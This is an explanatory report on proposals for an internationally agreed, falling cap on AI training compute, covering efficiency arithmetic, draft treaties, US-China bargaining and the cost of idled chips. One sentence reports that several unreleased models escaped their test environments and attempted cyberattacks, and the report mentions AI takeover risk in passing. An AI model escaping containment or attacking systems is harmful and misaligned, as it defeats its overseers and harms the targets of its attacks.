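# Would Rival States Accept a Falling Cap on AI Training Compute?

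## What is a falling compute cap, and who has proposed one?

A falling compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train an AI model, which the parties lower over time. Its advocates want governments, above all the United States and China, to adopt one so that no company or state trains a system it cannot control. The limit would have to fall because researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. So far the idea has appeared only in essays and draft treaties.

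### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of data, gradually adjusting the model to give better answers. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and to run it afterwards. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish this total from FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Some proposals limit both.

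An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick for computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 32 years, or a thousand chips 12 days. Real runs take two or three times as long because chips seldom work at full speed. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By 2025 about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, the first of them GPT-4, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, in the *Summary* of its draft agreement.

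*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives two reasons for counting FLOP when the concern is what a model can do. First, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Second, chips, unlike ideas, are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. The review also records the objection that a FLOP figure is a rough proxy for danger, because the link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature.

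Training compute is a rough measure of a model's capability, partly because it is only one of the two things that make a model better. The other is more efficient algorithms (Barnett, 2025). Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, and it rises as researchers improve their methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that it has historically tripled each year, which means developers need about a third of the operations they needed the year before to reach the same capability. Other estimates differ.

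The consequence for a cap is simple arithmetic. If the cap at signing is C, then the cap that holds capability constant after t years is C divided by 3^t. For a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP:

| Years after signing | Cap that holds capability constant | What an unchanged cap of 10^24 would buy, in FLOP at signing-year efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
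| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

So a fixed cap loosens in effect. By the third year, a developer who stays exactly at the limit can get results that would have taken 27 times as much compute when the agreement was signed.

The schedule depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to improve. After three years, the cap should be 1.25 × 10^23 if efficiency only doubles each year, but 10^21 if it grows tenfold each year. Parties who wrote the reductions into a treaty in advance could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, which is why most proposals leave the number to later review. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts run a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. They want a substantial safety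 margin because the tests are imprecise. No margin fully removes the method's lag, since the panel learns about a more efficient technique only after somebody has used it and let the panel see the result.

### Holding capability still, or pushing it down

A falling cap can hold permitted AI capability steady, slow its growth or reduce it, depending on how fast the cap falls. If efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier example, a cap that falls to a third of its level each year keeps permitted capability constant. A cap that halves each year lets permitted models keep improving, but more slowly, and after three years it allows the equivalent of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. A cap that falls tenfold each year leaves the parties, after three years, with 2.7% of the effective compute they started with.

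A constant-capability cap falls only fast enough to offset gains in efficiency. A government that accepts one gives up growth in capability, but its companies may still train models as good as the best they could lawfully train on the first day. Each run needs fewer chips than the last, so the government must also accept a growing stock of hardware that it may no longer use for large training runs. Under a capability-reducing cap, the government must forbid its companies to train models that they could lawfully train a year earlier, perhaps while older and better models are still in service, and it must believe that its rival is doing the same. A minister can present cuts that only offset efficiency gains as maintaining an existing agreement, but each cut in capability is a new concession.

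The starting level complicates the distinction. If a cap starts far below the compute used to train companies' existing models, it imposes one very large cut on the day it takes effect, even if every later cut only offsets better algorithms.

### From an essay in Time to draft treaties

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, presented the idea to general readers in a March 2023 Time essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called on governments to shut down all the large computer clusters and training runs, set a ceiling on training compute, and "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training" algorithms. This is a constant-capability cap, at least in its stated purpose. The passage gives no figure or timetable.

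A full treaty text followed in November 2023, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* by Miotti and Wasil (2023). States would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP for both civilian and military use, and developers would have to show that they follow safety rules above 10^21 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil write in the summary that these thresholds "will need to be lowered over time", but the articles themselves are weaker. Article III requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the higher threshold, and it recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute as algorithms improve, but it does not require them to lower either threshold or give a formula for doing so. The draft also has no default rule, meaning a provision for what happens to the cap if a review ends without agreement. Article VI leaves later adjustments to an international agency, which the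 parties only agree to negotiate about. The agency could also lift the ban if it finds compelling evidence that developers can build human-level AI safely, so the draft is not a ratchet, meaning a rule under which limits can tighten but are not meant to loosen.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and three co-authors, is a broader plan to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years. Its executive summary describes institutions and phases but does not promise to lower a limit over time. A related brief from the campaign group ControlAI, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP and a board with the power to define the key thresholds, but does not specify whether the board should raise or lower them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) is more explicit. It proposes that an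 international agency could lower the computation limit if better algorithms made that necessary, or raise it if the agency judged a higher limit safe.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the starting figures from several of these plans. They argue for lowering the figures over time because dangerous capabilities need less compute as algorithms improve, so a fixed threshold would eventually miss them. Better hardware is a separate problem because it lets developers run the same number of operations in smaller buildings, which are harder for inspectors to find.

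| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | How the figures can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 10^21 | Yearly review; later, an agency adjusts them |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | A board defines them, in the ControlAI brief |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | An agency may lower or raise the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | An expert panel revises the limit, guided by tests |
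| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | A technical body updates them, subject to veto |

The bans, at 10^24 and 10^27, differ by a factor of a thousand. If training efficiency triples each year, a cap fixed at 10^24 would permit roughly the same capabilities after a little over six years as a cap of 10^27 permits at the start. The starting number therefore matters about as much as several years of later reductions, and it determines whom the agreement restricts immediately. A ban at 10^24 would have ruled out new training runs as large as those behind any of the models above 10^25 that MIRI counted in 2025, while a ban at 10^27 would have allowed nearly all of them.

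Existing laws set compute thresholds similar in size to the proposed caps, but exceeding them triggers duties rather than a ban on the training run. Scholefield and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act, which marks models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. The EU law does offer a precedent for revising a limit, because the European Commission can update the threshold as technology changes. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a recommendation from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revisit such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

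### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues in MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed text so far in November 2025. Its fifteen articles set out a bargain between the United States and China that other states would join later. The parties would ban training runs above a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between that and a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP would need prior approval and supervision, and the American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to consent. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training developers use to improve a finished model.

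An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A technical body under it would track chips, monitor how their owners use them, and update the thresholds within limits the Council controls. States would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into monitored facilities. The draft provides for sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. The authors expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, while existing models stay in use.

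Unlike a plain falling cap, this draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues would prohibit or control work on algorithms that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because slower progress in algorithms would let the cap fall more slowly. At peak speed, sixteen H100s, the draft's own limit, need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of threefold gains, the same result would take only 3.7 × 10^22 operations (see the table of yearly reductions above), which the same chips could perform at that speed in less than four weeks. A cluster small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities could therefore match in a month or two what the agreement had banned at signing. The parties would have to shrink the permitted cluster along with the cap, and before long the rules would reach ordinary consumer computers.

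That replaces one hard problem with another, because governments can count chips far more easily than they can observe what a researcher is thinking about. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They acknowledge that the plan would give up the American lead in AI, and that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose working toward a halt in stages, starting with limited information sharing and early research on verification methods. The two countries would jointly test those methods later, while they negotiate limits on training.

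### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a rival design that reverses the usual cap. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among the six authors, and reports that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The group calls the new scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes its premise that America makes only good choices while everybody else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. The scenario can show how a deal might work, but it is weak evidence that states would sign one.

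Plan A lets the world's stock of compute keep growing and holds back software instead. Capability still rises, mostly through more hardware, and the plan aims for a pace that safety research can match. Chip owners avoid much of the loss that a falling cap would cause, and data centres are large enough for rivals to see. A reader commenting on the plan's announcement warned that if somebody finds a much better algorithm, far more computing power will be available to run it.

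Another participant in that discussion preferred the opposite arrangement, called "Plan A*". Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithmic research continue, slowed by the shortage of chips for experiments. This is closer to the logic of a falling cap than Plan A is. The participant guessed, without a model, that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years. Others objected that neither version does enough to stop researchers from publishing a method that needs little compute. So the people who most want a slowdown have not settled whether an agreement should restrict chips or algorithms.

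### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government has agreed to a compute cap, fixed or falling, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, have agreed to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported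 in November in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

Trump has made conflicting remarks about regulation. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). A cap that bound China equally might meet his earlier condition, but it is hard to reconcile with his later remark.

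Britain wants a wider agreement, but its proposal does not include a limit on training compute. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

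## Which states would lose most as the cap fell?

The United States has the most hardware to lose under any version of a falling cap. China and later arrivals would mostly lose growth they have not had yet, which a government that expects to catch up may find just as hard to give up. Diplomats have not yet had to decide whether a cap would limit the size of each training run or each country's total compute, or whether the cuts would preserve today's proportions or close the gap between countries, and each state's losses would depend on both choices.

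### Three ways to divide the cuts

Each draft treaty's ban sets a single limit on compute per training run, which would fall for all countries at once. This limit does not restrict how many chips a country owns or how many permitted runs it carries out.

The parties could instead give each state a quota of total compute and cut every quota by the same percentage, which would preserve the existing ratios between states. The naval treaties between the world wars similarly fixed fleets by ratio. Or the parties could let the quotas converge on one equal figure. Large holders would then make most of the cuts, while small holders would keep their quotas or even see them increase.

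Suppose state A holds 80 units of compute and state B holds 8.

| Rule | A afterwards | B afterwards | A gives up | B gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both quotas once | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Halve both quotas three times | 10 | 1 | 70 | 7 |
| Equal ceiling of 8 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 0 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | up to 20 | 60 | 0, and may add 12 |
| One limit per training run | 80 | 8 | no chips | no chips |

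If A starts with 80 units and B with 8, each halving takes ten times as many units from A as from B, but A still has ten times as much as B. Both governments can call that outcome unfair and cite accurate figures. B may also reach a level too low to be useful long before A does. After three halvings, B has 1 unit and A has 10, which is more than B had at the start.

Under an equal ceiling of 8, B loses nothing compared with what it owns today. But if B expected to have 40 units within a few years, it loses 32 units compared with that forecast. A also plans to grow, so measuring losses against forecasts makes them larger for both states, and the two will argue about the forecasts.

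### What the leader keeps under an equal limit

A single limit per run leaves A, the leader, with ten times as much compute as B, although it looks like the most even-handed of the three. It does restrict A in one respect, because A can no longer combine its 80 units into a training run that B could never match. If a unit is a thousand H100s, one unit can perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days at peak speed, so both states can train at the limit. But A can carry out 80 such runs at once, compared with 8 for B, and can test ten times as many ideas and serve ten times as many users.

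The leader also keeps the models it trained before the agreement, and the reductions that make the cap effective protect those models from competition. The MIRI draft, for example, leaves existing models in service. Suppose a company in A finishes a model with 10^25 FLOP the day before a cap of 10^24 takes effect, and B has nothing comparable. If efficiency triples each year and the cap stays fixed, a company in B can lawfully match that model after about two years. If the cap halves each year, B needs nearly six. If the cap falls just fast enough to cancel the efficiency gains, B never matches it, and if the cap falls faster, B drops further behind every year.

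This protection is incomplete. A company can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or steal the stronger model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. By the same reasoning, B can keep learning from A's old models as long as A sells access to them. The parties could deliberately eliminate the leader's advantage by making it retire or share its strongest models, but the leader would count either as a further loss.

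Between the United States and China, this advantage may be small. The leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). China is much further behind in chips than in models, so a per-run limit would suit it better than proportional quotas, provided the limit took effect while the models were still close. A country with no frontier models would have much more reason to object.

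### Who holds the compute

The 80-to-8 example is close to the real distribution. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had 75% of AI supercomputer capacity, with China second. Companies owned 80% of the world total, up from 40% in 2019, so most of the American loss would fall first on private owners, whom a government might have to compensate.

American companies are still building compute clusters. A June 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment estimated that the largest companies would spend about $670 billion on them this year, roughly 2% of US GDP. The report called the American lead fragile because electricity, permits and political support are getting harder to secure at home, while China and the Gulf states try to attract or build more capacity.

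Europe has little compute to give up now but plans to build much more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European capacity will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, with France owning 37% of it. If proportional quotas took effect in 2027, France would lose most of its planned expansion but very little existing hardware.

### Two complaints that pull against each other

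A compute-rich state can object that its companies took the financial risk of building its lead and its voters put up with the power plants, yet equal quotas would leave it level with a rival that did neither. The lead also protects it against cheating. If state A has ten times as much compute as state B, A has time to respond when B secretly breaks the agreement, but if they start level, a successful cheat moves ahead at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical study of restraint between two AI powers, states the general condition that an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance.

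The late entrant objects that the agreement would bar it from a level that others had already reached. Chinese officials made a version of this objection in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The essay also urged the American government to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to preserve its lead, and that a foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". These reactions were to a proposal that paired restraint with a chip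 embargo, so they are weaker evidence of how China would respond to a limit that bound both countries and came with access to chips.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that it is difficult to satisfy one complaint without aggravating the other. He is discussing Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deal between the United States and China. The terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for its firms to catch up, are those most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman argues that inspectors can confirm each side's compliance but cannot make a bad division of the benefits acceptable.

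### How Plan A would move the shares

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed attempt to satisfy the late entrant. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Tom Davidson, a researcher who likes the plan's basic logic but criticises parts of it, gives its compute shares in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He also says the world's total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The last column below follows from his figures.

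| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth in compute held |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | about 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

China's chip stock goes from a tenth of the American total to more than half of it, and the rest of the world gains even more. Every country's stock is growing, so none has to give up any chips. Negotiators of a falling cap would not have that growth to share out. If the world total stayed at 100 units, the United States would have to give up 45 of its 80 units to reach the same shares.

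Davidson objects that this convergence would strengthen China if the deal failed. China would have nearly caught up in compute and, through public research, caught up in algorithms, so it would enter the resulting race in a much better position than it has today. As a partial safeguard, Plan A has each country keep some compute in "cold storage" in the old 80/8/12 proportions. If the two powers destroyed each other's working data centres, as the plan allows after a violation, the American advantage in chips would return. But China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips, and Davidson thinks its industrial strength could then plausibly make it dominant.

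He calls the objection "far from decisive" because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. He would still like a version that did more to maintain the present balance. Proportional quotas would maintain the balance in chips, but the late entrant's complaint would then apply in full again.

The objection is stronger against a falling cap with equal quotas, at least if A has to dismantle its surplus. After going from 80 units to 8, A would start a new race on equal terms with B. If A may keep the other 72 units in sealed storage, it keeps its insurance, but B will notice that A could recover its whole lead by breaking the seals.

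### Goldstein and Salib's threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will refuse any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. They published the paper on 6 October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slowdown and several unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

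If they are right about what China will refuse, some of the designs above will fail. Proportional quotas would write China's second place into the treaty. A per-run limit that held capability constant would lock in the disadvantage of any country whose best model was behind on the day of signing. Convergence would avoid the problem, and so might a deal with an end date, but the United States has the strongest reasons to resist convergence. A threat gets around this difficulty by making refusal worse for China. Beijing would then compare the offer with a future in which Washington was actively holding it back, and might prefer an imperfect deal.

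Goldstein and Salib earlier put more weight on cooperation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response was to collaborate. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Neither state would then come second, because both would own the leading model. Under the 2026 proposal the two states would still compete, so the proposal has to address which one leads.

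A threat of this kind works only if the United States can withhold something China needs. Advanced chips and the machines that make them are the obvious candidates, but Washington already restricts them, so it has less left to threaten. Wider trade pressure has also become somewhat less effective. China has diversified its trading partners and reduced its dependence on the American market, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, and it has shown that it will retaliate by withholding critical minerals and magnets. A threat might also confirm the suspicion that a slowdown is meant to contain China. Washington could instead offer to lift existing restrictions, which Beijing would find harder to present as an attack.

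### Does China need a deal?

Plan A assumes that China will want an agreement because it would otherwise fall behind and lose its power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this. It estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, rare earths, older types of semiconductor and much else. China would need a deal only if the American lead lasts, AI advances so fast that eight months brings general dominance, and Chinese leaders believe this in time. The paper treats all three conditions as uncertain, and argues that a "rising and confident power" is unlikely to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history on such grounds.

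One of the plan's authors conceded in reply that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or if its leaders did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind generally gains more from one than the side in front. The critic accepted the point. A change in the race might therefore change which country asks for an agreement without making an agreement more likely.

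*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 study of chips that could enforce treaty limits, treats the decision to join as a bet. A state compares the agreement with its chance of winning a race, the value of winning and the risk that the race ends in catastrophe. On values the study considers plausible, a leader with an 80% chance of winning may still do better by joining. If the leader hesitates, the trailing state can offer concessions.

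A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a state's confidence in winning affects the terms it would accept. An even-handed agreement is worth 1 to each state, victory in a race is worth 2, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. A race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that expects to win 80% of the races that avoid catastrophe values racing at 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28, so it would reject an even-handed agreement. A laggard that expects to win the other 20% values racing at 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32, so it would accept much less than an even share. If concessions can shift value between the states without loss, a split of 1.4 to 0.6 leaves both better off than a race.

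If the laggard instead puts its own chance at 60%, while the leader still puts its own at 80%, the laggard values racing at 0.96. Together the two states demand 2.24 from an agreement worth only 2 in total, so no division satisfies both. This example illustrates the critic's worry about a confident China. Goldstein and Salib's threat would work by pushing the laggard's estimate back down. At 30%, the laggard would value racing at 0.48, and a bargain would be possible again.

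So the dispute is partly about what Chinese leaders believe, and outsiders have little evidence of that. In *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that Americans who fear a slowdown would let China win have misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles that worried Americans in the late 1950s. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that China may feel compelled to try if the story of a race becomes widely believed. A government that is not racing might find a cap on the largest training runs easy to accept. It might equally see no reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent something it does not expect.

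The diplomatic record suggests the second reaction. In 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges that China is far less likely to accept limits on its own AI development. Washington and Moscow made no progress in nuclear talks until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months, and Chinese leaders have not been through a similar crisis. Friedman adds that they might fully understand the danger and still prefer a less capable AI industry under their own control.

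### States outside the agreement

Even if the two largest powers signed, other states could stay out, and some would have good reasons to, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team discusses in a defence of its draft. Monitoring is expensive for a small economy with little intelligence capacity. Firms in countries that stay out can undercut firms that must pay for compliance, so both have reason to lobby against joining. A country that stays out can also attract researchers who want to continue work the agreement forbids, and because few people have the relevant skills, a handful of arrivals could make a difference.

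MIRI proposes incentives for states to join. Members could use the coalition's supervised clusters for beneficial applications. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer ones would cover much of the cost of monitoring. The parties could also allow developing countries a slower timetable, as the ozone agreement did. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If that failed, the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans and sabotage prohibited projects.

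Chip denial is the strongest of these measures because so few companies control the supply chain. American companies design most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, and three Korean and American companies make most of the necessary memory. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and its close allies all joined, countries that stayed out could not realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and their existing chips would wear out.

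That same narrowness gives a few smaller states strong bargaining power. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose sales under a falling cap, and the coalition could not do without them. Friedman expects them to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees, and he criticises Plan A for treating worldwide participation as easy. Gulf states would also have a business to protect, since they offer energy and capital to data-centre developers. A country with neither chips nor chip factories gives up much less by joining, and the offer of supervised compute may be worth more to it than the right to train large models it could not afford anyway.

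China's position also matters because it can make a rival offer. Emily Weinstein of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Axios that China often supplies AI models and the infrastructure to run them free or at much lower cost (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). If China stayed outside the agreement, countries that Washington cut off could turn to Beijing. If it joined, the same cheap supply could become one of the coalition's main incentives.

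The coalition would also need more members as the cap fell. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years 37 H100s could do the work that took 1,000 at the start. By then, a country that the founders could safely ignore at signing might have enough chips in a single university to train a model that the agreement forbids.

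## What would happen to chips and data centres left idle by a lower cap?

Most AI chips would still earn revenue under a lower cap, because it would restrict training new models but let companies keep running existing ones. Owners would still lose some money on stranded compute, meaning chips and data centres that lose value because a cap forbids their most profitable use. The size of that loss affects how hard companies would fight each reduction and how much a government might have to pay them.

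### What a training cap forbids and what it leaves

Under a cap on training runs, owners may still train smaller models and run existing ones for customers (inference). The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body approve larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An owner who moves a chip from training to inference loses only the difference between what the two jobs earn. The building, with its power connection and cooling, can house other computers.

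Few chips are used for the training runs that a cap would ban. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Most of the R&D compute goes to experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs that produce released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

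If OpenAI's earlier ratio still held in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of its compute. The share left idle would probably be larger, because many experiments are worth little if no large model can follow. It would reach half if the company had no reason to continue any of its R&D. But Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If the other four divide their compute as OpenAI does, ending all R&D at the five would free less than a quarter of the world's AI chips.

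The cap's starting level determines when hardware would become idle. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about four months to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP and less than three hours to complete one of 10^24. Large clusters would therefore lose work at each step down from a cap of 10^27, whereas nearly all of the loss would come on the first day if the cap started at 10^24.

Inspection could leave more chips idle than the cap itself. Under the MIRI draft, owners must switch off hardware if inspectors cannot verify its use. The technical body may also slow chips down or restrict the connections between them, so that the chips can run models but not train them.

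Owners of chips freed from training would also need to find customers for them. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply, so for now the chips could be used for that. But some of that demand exists because each new model can do things the last one could not. If capability stopped improving, demand might level off just as the chips now on order arrived, and rental prices would fall even for chips never used for training.

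### Spending and the life of a chip

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that these four companies, Oracle and four Chinese companies will together spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

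These companies now spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, up from three or four. But in early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was moving so fast, and took a charge of about $920 million, mostly on machines it had decided to retire early (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). The investor Michael Burry thinks the industry's assumed lives are still too long, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that software can keep old hardware productive (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

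Chips can physically last longer than either figure. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google retired its last P100 chips from its cloud service in September 2026, nine years after launch, and that none of the older models Google and Microsoft have withdrawn had stopped working. Zeoli adds that a chip earns most of its money early in life. A cap that idles a chip in its fifth year therefore costs the owner much less than one that idles it in its first.

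### One year's notice compared with four

A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose companies spend a steady $500 billion a year on AI equipment. That is about two-thirds of what the four American companies will spend this year, and two-thirds is the share of an AI data centre's cost that goes on equipment, according to 李, in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (the title asks whether the AI boom is planting a "depreciation time bomb"). The other assumptions are:

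- Equipment loses a fifth of its purchase price each year and is worth nothing after five.
- The cut removes the best use of a quarter of it, the upper figure from the shares above.
- That quarter keeps half of its remaining value in other work.
- Companies stop buying equipment for the banned use on the day governments announce the cut.

With n years' notice, the newest affected chip is n years old when the cut takes effect, and the affected equipment is worth $125 billion × (5 − n)² / 10.

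| Notice | Value of affected equipment at the cut | Loss to owners |
|---|---|---|
| None | $312.5 billion | $156 billion |
| One year | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| Four years | $12.5 billion | $6 billion |

The same cut costs owners sixteen times as much with one year's notice as with four years' notice. Even the loss with one year's notice, $100 billion, equals only about seven weeks of the four companies' capital spending.

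Spending has grown fast. If it had doubled every year until it reached $500 billion at the announcement, the losses would be about $48 billion and $5 billion. If companies could not cancel orders for the first year after the announcement, the losses would be $156 billion and $25 billion. These figures exclude the profits companies would have made on chips they never bought and the sales chipmakers would lose.

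### Sunk investment and the next cut

Once a company has bought a chip, it can no longer put the money into something else, so it gains from anything that lets the chip earn more. On the assumptions above, postponing the one-year cut by another year would reduce the loss from $100 billion to $56 billion, provided companies bought nothing for the banned use in the meantime. Owners would therefore have a $44 billion incentive to lobby for the delay. A timely cut would lower the risk of disaster, but that benefit is spread over everybody, and no company can enter it in its accounts.

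The lobby would extend well beyond the companies that own chips. Anthropic rents nearly all its hardware. It has $895.4 billion of compute commitments and took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The company can meet them only by growing, and a cap that held capability constant would make growth harder. If such a developer could not pay, the cloud companies and their lenders would share the loss, so they too would want the next cut delayed.

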